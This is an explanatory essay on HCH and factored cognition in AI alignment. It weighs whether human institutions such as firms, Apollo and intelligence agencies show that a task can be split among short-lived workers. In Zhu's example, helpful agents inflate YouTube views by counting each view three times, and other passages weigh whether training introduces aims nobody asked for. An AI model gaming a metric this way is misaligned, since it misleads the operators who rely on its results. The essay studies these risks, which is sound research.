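# Whether successful human institutions show that HCH-style decomposition can work

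## What HCH is and why its workers have so little time and context

HCH is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. This makes a tree, with the original question at the top and the smaller questions it breaks into below. At every point, a human-like worker thinks briefly about a single question and sees little else. Some alignment researchers have a plan for training AI systems to match what such a tree would do. The plan is of little use unless many workers with so little time and context can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Firms, scientific fields and governments look like relevant evidence, because they do very large things with people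 who each have limited time and know a small part of the whole. Researchers have used them to support HCH and to attack it, and some think they are a poor guide either way.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the idea of HCH in January 2016 and again on the Alignment Forum as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Let H(Q; M) be Hugh's answer to question Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine for which HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH) for every question Q. Christiano offered this as his most precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

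Readers of Christiano's post quickly noticed that HCH fails if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because each copy asks the next and nobody does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh instead answer whatever he can himself and split everything else into easier questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three lemmas, and send those down. The copy who receives the first lemma might split it into three simpler ones, and so on until a copy gets a lemma he can prove himself. The proofs then come back up. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that the definition might have several solutions, some of them bizarre, such as an answer that brainwashes every Hugh who reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition does not pick out one machine if the chain of questions never ends, and said that ruling out a bad solution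 would take separate work. A tree of finite depth avoids the problem because the workers on the bottom row have to answer alone.

Strictly speaking, HCH is a family of trees, because someone has to choose which human is copied and how long each copy may think. Whether HCH can do a given task can depend on both choices.

### Weak HCH and strong HCH

In weak HCH, workers pass questions down the tree and answers back up, and have no other way to communicate. A worker cannot message its peers or ask the worker above what a question is for. Vaniver noted that such a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times because its branches cannot see each other's work. In strong HCH, workers can also message one another, and they can read and write to a shared external memory. Many people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano came to mean the strong one, so two people who disagree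 about what HCH could do may simply have different versions in mind.

Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can split up thinking in this way, gives an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker asks an assistant for the size of a football field and gets back the answer with a reference to the assistant's current state. The worker can then use that reference to ask, "What about a soccer field?" This fails with real people because nobody can save a person's state of mind and reload it later. Ought instead gave the follow-up to a different person, along with the first person's written workspace, and accepted the loss of whatever the first person had in their head. So in any version made of real people, even the strong one, workers can only draw on what earlier workers wrote down.

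### One worker's session

Ought called its project factored cognition, meaning solving a thinking task by recursively splitting it into small subtasks for separate workers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea by asking what a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. They can answer many questions, but not one about an unfamiliar area of physics. Now suppose the person could also delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of their own, and get the answers back immediately. Suppose each copy could do the same. Ought wanted to know what, if anything, the person still couldn't do.

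The idea depends on self-contained subtasks, which a worker can solve without knowing the larger task. If the larger task is a hard physics problem, a person could solve a self-contained piece of it without ever having seen the problem or knowing that it involves physics. Ought asked for something slightly weaker, contributions that were "mostly context-free". In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, people generally know what the team is working on.

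In a May 2018 talk, Ought described what the worker sees. The worker opens a workspace that holds one question, and can write notes on a scratchpad, ask subquestions, and reply. If the question is 351 × 5,019, the worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950, then asks someone to add those two numbers and 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who sees the same kind of workspace and can split the question again.

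Each workspace also has a budget, which caps the size of the tree. When a worker asks a subquestion, they decide how much of their remaining budget it may use, and they get back whatever it doesn't use.

In the thought experiment, time stops for a worker who is waiting for an answer. Real people go on thinking while they wait, which gives them extra time. Ought therefore preferred to bring in a new person at every wait. One worker handles everything up to the first subquestion, a second takes over the workspace when the answer arrives, and so on. The multiplication above would need four people at the top level alone.

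Workers also need a way to work with long documents. A worker asking why a novel's protagonist crashed the car cannot paste the novel into a subquestion, and a worker who delegates an essay cannot receive the whole essay as a short reply. Ought's solution was pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can pass a label on without opening it, or open it and see, for example, the book's first sentences and another label for the rest. A tree of workers can therefore handle a text that none of them has read in full.

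### Why the workers are short-lived and isolated

Nobody plans to hire people to fill the whole tree. Instead, the plan is to train a model to imitate it by alternating amplification, which makes a system more capable by letting it consult copies of itself, with distillation, which trains one faster model to imitate the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the process. A human takes a question, writes subquestions, gets answers to them from several copies of the current model, and combines those into a final answer. The model then trains on the pairs of question and final answer. At first the model's answers are random and the human is effectively working alone, so the model learns to answer questions that a human can answer unaided. In later rounds the human has slightly useful assistants and can answer slightly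 harder questions, which the model also learns to answer. Each round adds about one level to the tree that the model imitates, but the people running the process only have to carry out one level at a time. The decomposition is discarded at the end, and the final model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

HCH's workers get 15 minutes because a project can collect thousands of samples of what people do in that time, but hardly any of what they do in ten years. Splitting a question is also easier to learn than answering it. In tests by Christiano and colleagues, a model needed tens of thousands of examples to learn the splitting step, compared with tens of millions to learn the tasks directly. They tested five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the human. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether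 people can split up interesting real problems.

Isolation has a different purpose, which is to rule out what Ought calls "unobserved latent state". If a worker has seen only the workspace, and only for a few minutes, whatever led to their next action is either on the page or part of the general competence they arrived with. Somebody who had spent a month on the problem would have hunches and half-remembered dead ends that appear in no record, and a model trained on the record would be imitating actions taken partly for reasons the record left out. Some versions also limit a worker's reading to about a sentence, for fear that a manipulative text could corrupt one worker, who would then corrupt others.

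### One working year in 8,421 pieces

If every worker above the bottom level asks 20 subquestions, a tree with three levels below the top has 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 sessions. At 15 minutes each, they take about 2,105 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

If each worker has 15 minutes and asks 20 subquestions, down to a bottom row of 8,000 workers who ask none, the whole tree does about a year's work for one person. The bottom row does 95 per cent of it. The top worker has 45 seconds per subquestion to think of it, write it and read the answer. If every answer is 100 words long, the workers write some 842,000 words. The top worker reads 2,000 of them, which takes perhaps eight of the 15 minutes, and anything found on the bottom row has been summarised twice before it reaches the top. Another level would multiply the total hours by 20 and still leave the top worker 15 minutes.

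If workers send out all 20 questions at once, the tree could finish in about an hour, but then no question can build on the answer to an earlier one. If they wait for each answer before asking the next question, the tree takes the full 2,105 hours. As Ought pointed out, the chance that at least one call fails rises with the number of calls. If one session in a hundred goes wrong, this tree contains about 84 bad answers, and the quality of the final answer depends on how well the other workers notice them.

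A person employed for the same year would have several things that these workers do not.

| | An employee | A worker in weak HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Remembers last month's work and gets better at the job | Starts from nothing with each question |
| Colleagues | Can ask the next desk, or go back to the boss | Can only send questions down and an answer up |
| Knowledge of the purpose | Usually knows what the work is for | Sees one question, which may give no hint of the task above it |
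| Feedback | Tends to find out whether the work was any good | Never learns what became of the answer |

### Capability, cost and alignment

People who argue about HCH often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The capability question is whether a tree of such workers, however large, could solve a given problem at all. Ought observed that the workers could act as the parts of a computer, each carrying out one step, so a big enough tree can run any program. But the tree may lack the right program, which the workers have to come up with together in 15-minute pieces. Ought's example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. The usual reader has by then built up concepts by solving dozens of easier problems, and it is not obvious what would replace that. Some proponents are still confident enough to argue that weak HCH could imitate a whole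 corporation. When cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, ten questions per worker and a day for each worker, Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he granted that most people are less optimistic. That tree has about 1.1 billion one-day sessions, or three million years of work. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus. Ought later ran experiments with people on a far smaller scale.

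A tree might solve a problem but take an absurd amount of work to do it. Christiano and colleagues concede that splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and they rely on training to make up the difference. In their toy tests it largely did. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Any comparison with a firm has to allow for this, because a firm pays for every hour its staff work, whereas the plan for HCH is to pay people for a sample of the hours and have a model do the rest.

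The alignment question is whether the resulting system would still be trying to do what the human wanted. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists three separate conditions. Distillation must not introduce new aims, the step that combines many copies must not either, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities through delegation without limit. If only the delegation condition fails, the system still tries to do what the human wanted but stops becoming more capable. If training introduces other aims, the result may be a very capable system working towards something nobody asked for. The history of firms and governments offers little evidence about that risk, because no firm produces its staff by training them to imitate a committee. The argument from institutions is therefore mainly about capability and cost.

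## The view that institutions show HCH can work

People who think institutions support HCH make two different arguments. The argument from example is that economies already split huge tasks among people who understand only their own part, so perhaps hard thinking can be split in the same way. The argument from imitation is that a weak HCH could reproduce what one person does over a long time, and therefore what a team does, and so on up to an economy. Only the argument from example needs HCH to resemble a firm in the ways that matter, because in the argument from imitation, the firm is something HCH could simulate. Evidence that firms work quite unlike HCH would therefore weaken the first argument but might not affect the second.

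### The argument from example

Ought began its explanation of factored cognition by saying that splitting up tasks is nothing new and that modern economies depend on it. For example, somebody divides the job of creating an electric car into creating an engine and battery, designing the steering, and testing the car for safety, and other people divide those jobs again. The people at the bottom each do one small task and may have little idea how it relates to the car. Ought wanted to know whether difficult problems could be solved the same way, through small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture".

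Alex Zhu uses human teams to gauge the potential benefits of an AI assistant. Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* after many conversations with Christiano, who endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. Zhu guesses that 1,000 competent people working together for 10 years could make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war. The hope is that an AI assistant could provide similar benefits sooner and for less money than it takes to assemble such a team. The team's 10,000 working years equal about 80 million of HCH's 15-minute sessions.

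Large organisations do things every day that none of their members could do alone or even fully describe. This answers one natural objection to HCH, that a problem too big for one person to understand must also be too big for many people who each understand a small part of it. Anyone who doubts HCH therefore has to say which of its particular restrictions would make it fail. A proponent can add that the HCH tree has advantages no firm has had, since its workers are all as capable and motivated as the person at the top and their answers arrive immediately.

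Ought didn't claim that the car example settles whether HCH-style decomposition can work. Unlike HCH's workers, people in a car company know that they are making a car. Much of their work is also physical, whereas factored cognition is about tasks that produce information or an answer. The division of labour on an assembly line is weak evidence about whether people could divide up the thinking behind the car's design.

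AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019) covered what evidence would change Christiano's mind about the risk from AI. He said that he knew little about the relevant institutions and could learn from how well they solve analogous problems. He seems to have meant the institutions that will have to deal with AI, and he wasn't proposing them as a model for HCH, so his remark doesn't support this argument, though it can look as if it does.

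### Apollo as an illustration

Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, is a better illustration than a car factory because so much of the difficulty was in the design. But it is only an illustration, and Ought, Zhu and Christiano don't base their case on it.

Nobody could have known all the work on the Apollo program in detail. By NASA's usual count, some 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, along with about 20,000 companies and universities. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. IBM built the ring of instruments that guided the rocket. North American also built the capsule that carried the crew, Grumman built the lunar lander, and a laboratory at MIT designed the spacecraft's guidance system.

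The firms could work separately because they had agreed how their pieces would fit together. Interface control documents recorded these agreements, such as where the bolts went, what loads a joint had to bear, and which wire carried which signal. Engineers could then change things on their own side without consulting the other, as long as they left the interface alone. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme from 1967, later wrote that only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, so a single person could understand the whole interface. He thought ten times as many wires would probably have required a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

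Somebody also had to look after the whole. NASA's headquarters had its own systems engineers to check that the parts would work together, and hired a company called Bellcomm to help them. Low chaired a board that had to approve changes to the spacecraft. By his account, it met about 90 times in the two years before the first landing and considered some 1,700 proposed changes.

An interface document is like a very well-written subquestion in HCH, and the systems engineers are like the workers near the top of the tree. A proponent can fairly say that Apollo shows how little the engineers on one part of a huge design may need to know about another part. But the systems engineers spent years on the job, and engineers on both sides of an interface talked at length before they could write it down. This arrangement is closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH, and a worker with 15 minutes could not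 have done what Low did. Apollo is also a single success, picked from a field in which many large projects fail.

### The argument from imitation

Zhu claims that a weak HCH could simulate the cognitive labour of an economy the size of America's. The argument has the following steps.

1. A long train of thought can be cut into short sessions, done by different workers who pass on only what they write down, and still get about as far as one person would have got.
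2. So a weak HCH can imitate one person thinking for as long as you like.
3. A team is several people thinking for a long time and exchanging messages, so a weak HCH can imitate a team, and then a team of teams.
4. As far as its thinking goes, a corporation is teams of teams of teams.
5. An economy is many corporations communicating with one another.
6. So a weak HCH can imitate the thinking of an economy the size of the United States.

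Zhu starts at step 2 and treats it as fairly obvious. But step 2 holds only if step 1 is true, and the later steps add little risk of their own, so the argument depends mainly on step 1.

Going from one person to a team mostly requires passing messages. Workers in a weak HCH can't talk to each other, but the worker above them can pass messages between them. That worker asks for the notes that each of two colleagues would have after an hour, then gives both sets to new workers and asks them to continue. This is clumsy because each message has to go up the tree and down again, but it loses nothing that the colleagues would have put in writing.

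The simplest way to imitate one person is what Ought calls iteration. Each worker gets the problem and the previous worker's partial answer, improves the answer, and leaves notes for the next worker. Ought thought this was already much more powerful than a single session, as long as workers have time to read and write the notes.

A tree can do the same thing by repeatedly halving the work. Suppose a worker receives notes and an instruction to continue for 8,192 sessions. The worker asks someone to do the first 4,096, takes the notes that come back, and gives them to someone else to do the remaining 4,096. After 13 rounds of halving, each worker at the bottom spends one session reading the notes, thinking, and writing new ones. The 8,192 sessions add up to 2,048 hours, or about a working year. Workers higher up don't have to read the notes, since they can pass along a label that points to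 them.

So a weak HCH can easily arrange the sessions in order. But the argument also requires the worker in session 5,000, who has only 15 minutes and the notes, to act roughly like someone who had worked through the previous 4,999 sessions. It is less clear that the worker could do this.

Zhu's reason for optimism is that difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. For example, Zhu splits progress on a hard mathematical problem, which sounds indivisible, into thinking of possible angles of attack and trying each one. Each attempt may produce a new problem to treat in the same way. Thinking of angles of attack splits further into looking at particular features of the problem and asking whether you have solved anything similar. The board game Go is easy in principle, because workers can search through the possible moves. Recognising a picture is harder, but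 people can often point to the features that make a cat look like a cat. Translation is harder still, because people have little explicit knowledge of how they do it. Zhu reports Christiano's view that at some point you would probably have to fall back on a rule that one thing commonly goes with another, which you couldn't break down further.

How easily a task splits depends largely on whether its parts can be done independently. If you were choosing where to live from hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and had enough copies of yourself, you could have one judge a neighbourhood's safety and another its prices. Other copies would combine those reports into a verdict on the neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. This should work well, because a copy can judge prices in one neighbourhood without knowing what the other copies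 found. Mathematical research is often harder to split, because a failed attempt changes what seems worth trying next, sometimes for reasons the mathematician couldn't easily put into words.

Defenders of the argument also say that the tree doesn't have to literally imitate a person or a firm. It would be enough if a very large team of copies of a non-expert could together do as well as an expert. This is easier to believe, but it weakens the argument. If the tree isn't reproducing what people or firms do, their success no longer guarantees that the tree will succeed, and one needs some other reason to expect it.

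Ought treated step 1 as an open question. In the May 2018 talk, it asked whether factored cognition can "recover the ability of a single human working over time" for essentially all important tasks. It planned to try puzzles that people give up on, sleep on, and suddenly solve the next day. In July 2018, Ought reported that it had run only informal experiments with a single user. Its later relays, in which people took turns working on one problem, tested the question more directly.

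Zhu is also less confident in another answer in the same FAQ, about how the HCH of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks this sounds difficult for a weak HCH but possible for a strong one, which could keep its accumulated knowledge in the shared memory while the workers acted like ants in a colony. The doubt about weak HCH is hard to reconcile with the claim about the American economy, which does build rockets. A person who thinks for long enough can learn calculus or even invent it, so a tree that could imitate such a person should be able to do so too. Perhaps "difficult" only means that it would take a lot of resources. Otherwise Zhu has found a case where step 1 fails for weak HCH.

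### The universality threshold and Fermat's last theorem

HCH also differs from an economy in that it consists of copies of one person, while an economy includes physicists, lawyers and salespeople. For HCH to imitate any corporation, that person must be able, given enough time, to do the thinking of anyone who works there.

Christiano answers that people above some threshold are universal reasoners. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), which Christiano reviewed in part, describes this as the intuition that at least some people could solve any relevant task if they had enough time. Zhu reports that Christiano puts chimpanzees below the threshold and most humans past a certain level of intelligence above it. On this view, two people above the threshold may need very different amounts of time, but both eventually reach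 a good enough answer, so it would matter much less whom the tree copies.

Zhu tries to make this plausible with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, with the help of a great deal of mathematics that hadn't existed in Fermat's day. It seems absurd that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could ever prove it. Zhu thinks it seems absurd because we have poor intuitions about very long periods of thought, and offers this chain:

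- A person with an IQ of 180 could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic. Zhu finds this feasible because people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics.
- A person with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the person with 180 does in one.
- A person with an IQ of 140 could do in 100 years what the person with 160 does in one.
- A person with an IQ of 120 could do in 100 years what the person with 140 does in one.

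The person with an IQ of 120 therefore needs 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, which is 2 billion.

Zhu gives no evidence for the rate of 100 to one, but the argument hardly depends on the exact number. At 1,000 to one the answer would be 2 trillion years, which is still finite. The argument does depend on some rate existing at every step. If there are ideas that a person with an IQ of 120 would never have or never grasp, however long they thought, then the argument fails.

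The word "universal" can hide this problem. Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can carry out any computation by reflecting. A big enough tree can run any program, but that doesn't guarantee that it will find the one that proves Fermat's last theorem. History gives Zhu some support, since ordinary mathematicians did collectively get from arithmetic to Wiles's proof. But they did it over whole careers, and Zhu's imaginary thinker also has one continuous memory for 2 billion years. To turn that thinker into an HCH, we need step 1 again.

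### What would follow if the argument were sound

The argument from imitation, if sound, would show that some tree of short-lived workers could solve extremely hard problems. It would not show that the tree could do so with a practical amount of work. Two billion working years come to about 16 trillion sessions.

Proponents would reply that training makes it unnecessary to run the whole tree. In the halving scheme, each extra level doubles the number of sessions, so 44 levels are enough for 16 trillion, and even Zhu's thinker at 1,000 to one would need only about ten more levels. At one level per round of amplification and distillation, 44 rounds might be enough. This is why Ought could be unconcerned about computations that grow exponentially. But training would have to produce a faithful and much faster imitation in every round, and the existence of the tree is no evidence that it can.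 In 2018 Ought thought that some domains would almost certainly be hard to distill efficiently, even with much better machine learning than existed then.

The argument also would not show that the tree was safe. Nguyen presents HCH's power and its safety as separate intuitions. The safety intuition is that HCH would be corrigible, which roughly means that it would leave people in control and able to correct it, because it starts from human reasoning and splits tasks in ways that people understand and approve of. A tree could be powerful without being corrigible. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of well-meaning agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group, which does not know what the subgoal is for, competently pursues it by counting every view three times. Every agent was trying to help, but the operator got something nobody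 wanted. Zhu says that it remains an open question in Christiano's agenda how to make a collection of aligned agents more capable without introducing this kind of behaviour.

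## The view that institutions count against HCH

Critics of HCH think the same firms and governments are bad at dividing up thinking. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked at several start-ups, made this case in an August 2022 post that he called a rant. He renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He guessed that the people who find it plausible are mostly straight out of university, and that anyone who had done office work at a company with more than a dozen people would laugh at it.

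Wentworth warned that the post was deliberately one-sided. He wanted others to criticise his gut reactions, and said his considered opinions were usually more charitable. His evidence is mostly his own experience of organisations that were trying to grow. This is a small sample, and he asked readers to share their own experiences. His explanations for the failures are more useful than the sample because other people can check them.

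### Bureaucracies that already resemble HCH

One reader defended HCH by arguing that in a bureaucracy bosses give orders and subordinates obey, whereas in HCH the boss reads reports and decides for themselves. Wentworth replied that some bureaucracies already work this way. Government intelligence, for example, exists to support a leader who reads analysts' reports and then decides. In his experience, such organisations are no less dysfunctional than others. He also thought the reader was wrong about ordinary bureaucracies. No boss can write instructions that cover every situation, so subordinates make many judgement calls, much as judges do when a law doesn't settle a case.

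An intelligence agency resembles HCH much more closely than a car factory does, because it produces answers. Secrecy rules also keep many analysts from seeing one another's work, and roughly the same restriction applies to all workers in weak HCH. But Wentworth offers no figures on how often intelligence agencies fail compared with other organisations, and the agencies have an unusually hard job because the people they study are trying to deceive them.

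Defenders also say that HCH's workers would all want the same thing, while real officials have careers and rivals. Wentworth thinks most officials already mean well and that shared goals would not fix the problem, but other researchers disagree.

### Why good interfaces are scarce

Wentworth's own explanation is that people rarely find good new ways to split a problem. His argument builds on two posts he wrote in early 2020. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* collects cases where people on the same side failed to work together. At a car dealership, the salespeople don't know which cars the marketing staff are advertising because the two groups sit apart and rarely talk, so a customer who rings about an advertised car gets a confused answer. When American forces invaded Grenada in the 1980s, army and marine radios didn't work together. By Wentworth's account, an army officer who needed to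 reach a marine had to walk to a pay phone and get a line through Fort Bragg, in the United States.

Wentworth uses pay to judge how scarce coordination is. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers all earn a lot for getting other people to work together, and those who handle the more complicated cases tend to earn more. This is weak evidence, because a property developer also takes risks and needs land, money and contacts. Even if good coordinators are scarce, HCH could use any number of copies of one.

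Wentworth later answered the point about copying. If extra coordinators reliably helped, he would expect firms to keep hiring them until they took up the largest share of the budget, but most firms don't. So he suspects that each additional coordinator helps much less than the last. He grants that managers may hire too few because they don't want rivals, and that good coordinators are very expensive.

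In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth uses "interface" more broadly than the Apollo engineers did, for anything that translates between two structures that don't match. He begins with a fridge that belonged to the designer Don Norman. It had one control for the freezer and one for the fresh food, but only one thermostat and one cooling unit inside. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air, so each changed both temperatures. A clear explanation would be enough for a fridge's owner, but learning to translate for contract law or a computer system takes years, and lawyers and programmers earn their living by doing it.

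Wentworth also describes an argument he overheard about a web page. A designer wanted one part put at the top and everything else left where it was. The engineer kept saying that putting something at the top would push everything else down. They argued for about 30 minutes because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down. In weak HCH, the engineer would have received one written request and sent back a page with everything moved down. The designer could then have tried again, but with a new engineer who had the same software and didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

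Apollo doesn't contradict this. Wentworth agrees that good interfaces exist but says they are rare and valuable, and the engineers needed a lot of time and discussion to reduce the connection between rocket and spacecraft to about 100 wires. Organisations can also train people to translate between groups. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 required American officers who wanted senior posts to serve alongside other branches of the military first. Wentworth says the top commanders opposed the act but all praised it after the first Iraq war. Those officers learned to translate by spending time on both sides, which a worker who starts from nothing with each question can't do.

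### The lawyer and the business owner

Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. A person with a problem in a field they lack expertise in works with an AI model that knows a lot about that field, and the experiment tests whether the two can do as well as a human expert would. Wentworth liked the proposal but thought people could already see the result in everyday life. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner knows roughly what they want but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract. People have had this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and he doesn't think they have found a good general solution.

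He has no data on contracts, though he says he saw the same thing first-hand when comparing product designers who could code with those who couldn't. His comparison also sets a high standard. People hire lawyers, so an owner presumably does better with one than without one. One commenter attributed the problem to how little two human brains can tell each other, which may not limit AI systems in the same way. Copies of one person would at least share a vocabulary, but if one copy spends its session reading about contract law and the other doesn't, they partly face the same problem as the lawyer and the owner.

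The owner also can't easily tell whether the lawyer did a good job. Wentworth thinks this limits what HCH can do at any size. If the top worker can't tell real expertise from impressive fakery in some field, they probably can't tell who else could judge it either, and asking another worker to choose the judge only moves the difficulty down a level. Similarly, once someone has written the original question in English, it is already an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted. Wentworth says that in software, people often solve the wrong problem even after the boss has explained the whole thing to them without splitting it up.

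A defender of HCH replied that the top worker could pass the question on unchanged instead of splitting it. It could go to something like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another, and HCH could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on such checks. Workers unsure what their question meant could also follow a pointer back to the question above it, though this requires strong HCH.

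Wentworth answered that the people in the tree would have to know which checks to make. He argued that watching the tree at work wouldn't reveal what they had overlooked, because they would need to know already what was missing. The defender had in mind a hand-picked team in place of a single human. The defender was fairly confident that such a team, with a couple of weeks and an HCH to consult, would find fixes at least as good as the ones people had already suggested, though it might still miss something. The defender didn't claim that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer from it rather than an admission of its limits and some helpful suggestions. The defender was less sure about the practical training scheme, which can't include such elaborate arrangements.

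### One problem that nobody can split

Wentworth accepts that people split some problems extremely well, as in production lines and any competitive market in interchangeable goods. He would also be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he thinks these successes prove little, because people who want to use HCH to align AI would have to split that problem, then each of its parts, and so on. If they reach a single part that humans can't split without missing something crucial, the whole attempt may fail.

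This requirement is demanding. If a project contains 1,000 subproblems that need splitting, and the workers have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of splitting each one properly, they will split all 1,000 properly only about 37 per cent of the time. In practice the requirement may be less strict. A part that nobody can split does no harm if one worker can finish it in one session, and the workers may find a route that avoids it. Wentworth's argument needs at least one such part that is both too big for a session and unavoidable, but he doesn't name one.

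One reader objected that groups obviously do things that individuals can't. The reader said that among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the price at which a company sells or goes public rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person because they put in a hundred times the hours. For HCH, the question is whether they can do it when nobody does a large share of the thinking. He also suspected that success leads companies to hire, rather than the other way round, and noted that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The reader then wondered whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that people can split, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire. If so, big companies are poor evidence about problems that people can't split.

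Another reader guessed, from only a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows roughly with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do the work of 10. If this held for much larger groups, the 8,000 workers on the bottom row of a three-level tree would do the work of about 90. That loss would make the tree inefficient but not useless, and proponents are counting on training to deal with the inefficiency.

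### Ten people who keep explaining things

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who has worked on many engineering teams, doubts that people can divide design work as finely as HCH requires. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any of them could alone. But in his experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until each knows much of what the others know, because changes to one part of the design keep causing problems in other parts. Byrnes says that if a hundred people with a tenth of the time each took over the project, it would collapse, because nobody would understand their task well enough to do it.

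At his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, calculated how much signal would get through, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't the best on the team at any of these tasks, or even very good at some. He did them because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once somebody realised the team had slightly misunderstood the users' needs.

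Byrnes and the Apollo engineers could both be right, because a huge project can have simple boundaries between teams while the work inside each team is highly interdependent. In that case, the smallest unit that can do serious design work is something like ten people who talk every day, far more than one worker with 15 minutes. A defender of HCH could reply that Byrnes's comparison keeps the total hours fixed, and that HCH can use thousands of times more. But extra hours help only if some worker sees the laser, the algorithm and the users' needs together, and in weak HCH that worker has one session to notice the connection.

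Byrnes also compares people's knowledge to a colleague who sits quietly through a meeting until someone suggests an idea the colleague tried last week without success, and then speaks up. In factored cognition, he says, you come to the meeting, give your report and leave, so you aren't there when your knowledge turns out to matter. In strong HCH you could leave a note in the shared memory, but somebody would have to think to look for it. Byrnes described himself as "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition and was happy for people to try it.

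### Workers who live for a day

Wentworth and Byrnes mostly attack the argument from example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the argument from imitation in a 2018 post that included Christiano's replies. In an earlier conversation, he had asked Christiano what a big collection of small workers would look like. Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages to one another, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate. The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that the room as a whole appears to understand the language.

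Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives of the error without writing out the full table of them. He asks how clever workers could invent it if each starts out knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra in a day. One worker can leave notes on algebra, but the next starts again from arithmetic and has just a day to absorb them. Acceleration is a familiar example of a second derivative, but Yudkowsky picked this method because he thought no metaphor could explain it well enough for someone without real calculus to use it in a design.

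Yudkowsky accepts that the workers could carry out the steps of a program that does the inventing. But then they would be like the person in Searle's room. None of them would know whether the method was serving a good purpose or a bad one, so their good intentions would make no difference. Ought counts it in HCH's favour that a tree can run any program, while Yudkowsky sees that ability as the danger.

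Copying someone who already knew calculus would resolve this example, but the same difficulty would arise for any idea that takes that person more than a day to learn.

Christiano replied that one obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment". He couldn't test the example itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought he could do things that looked even harder to him. First he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail. On good intentions, Christiano said he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, systems go wrong when some process inside them is optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

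Yudkowsky also compared the scheme with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searches ahead through possible moves, learns to predict what the search will find, and then searches again from that better starting point. The rules of Go determine who won, which gives an outside measure of whether the program is improving. A network without an outside score might play a little better the longer it runs, up to some ceiling. Training it to jump ahead to its own later conclusions would only bring it to that ceiling faster. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't think this a strong objection, because he expects people, even people with little time, to reach good enough answers eventually. The success of firms and scientists doesn't help decide this, because they don't rely on reflection alone but are also corrected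 by customers and experiments.

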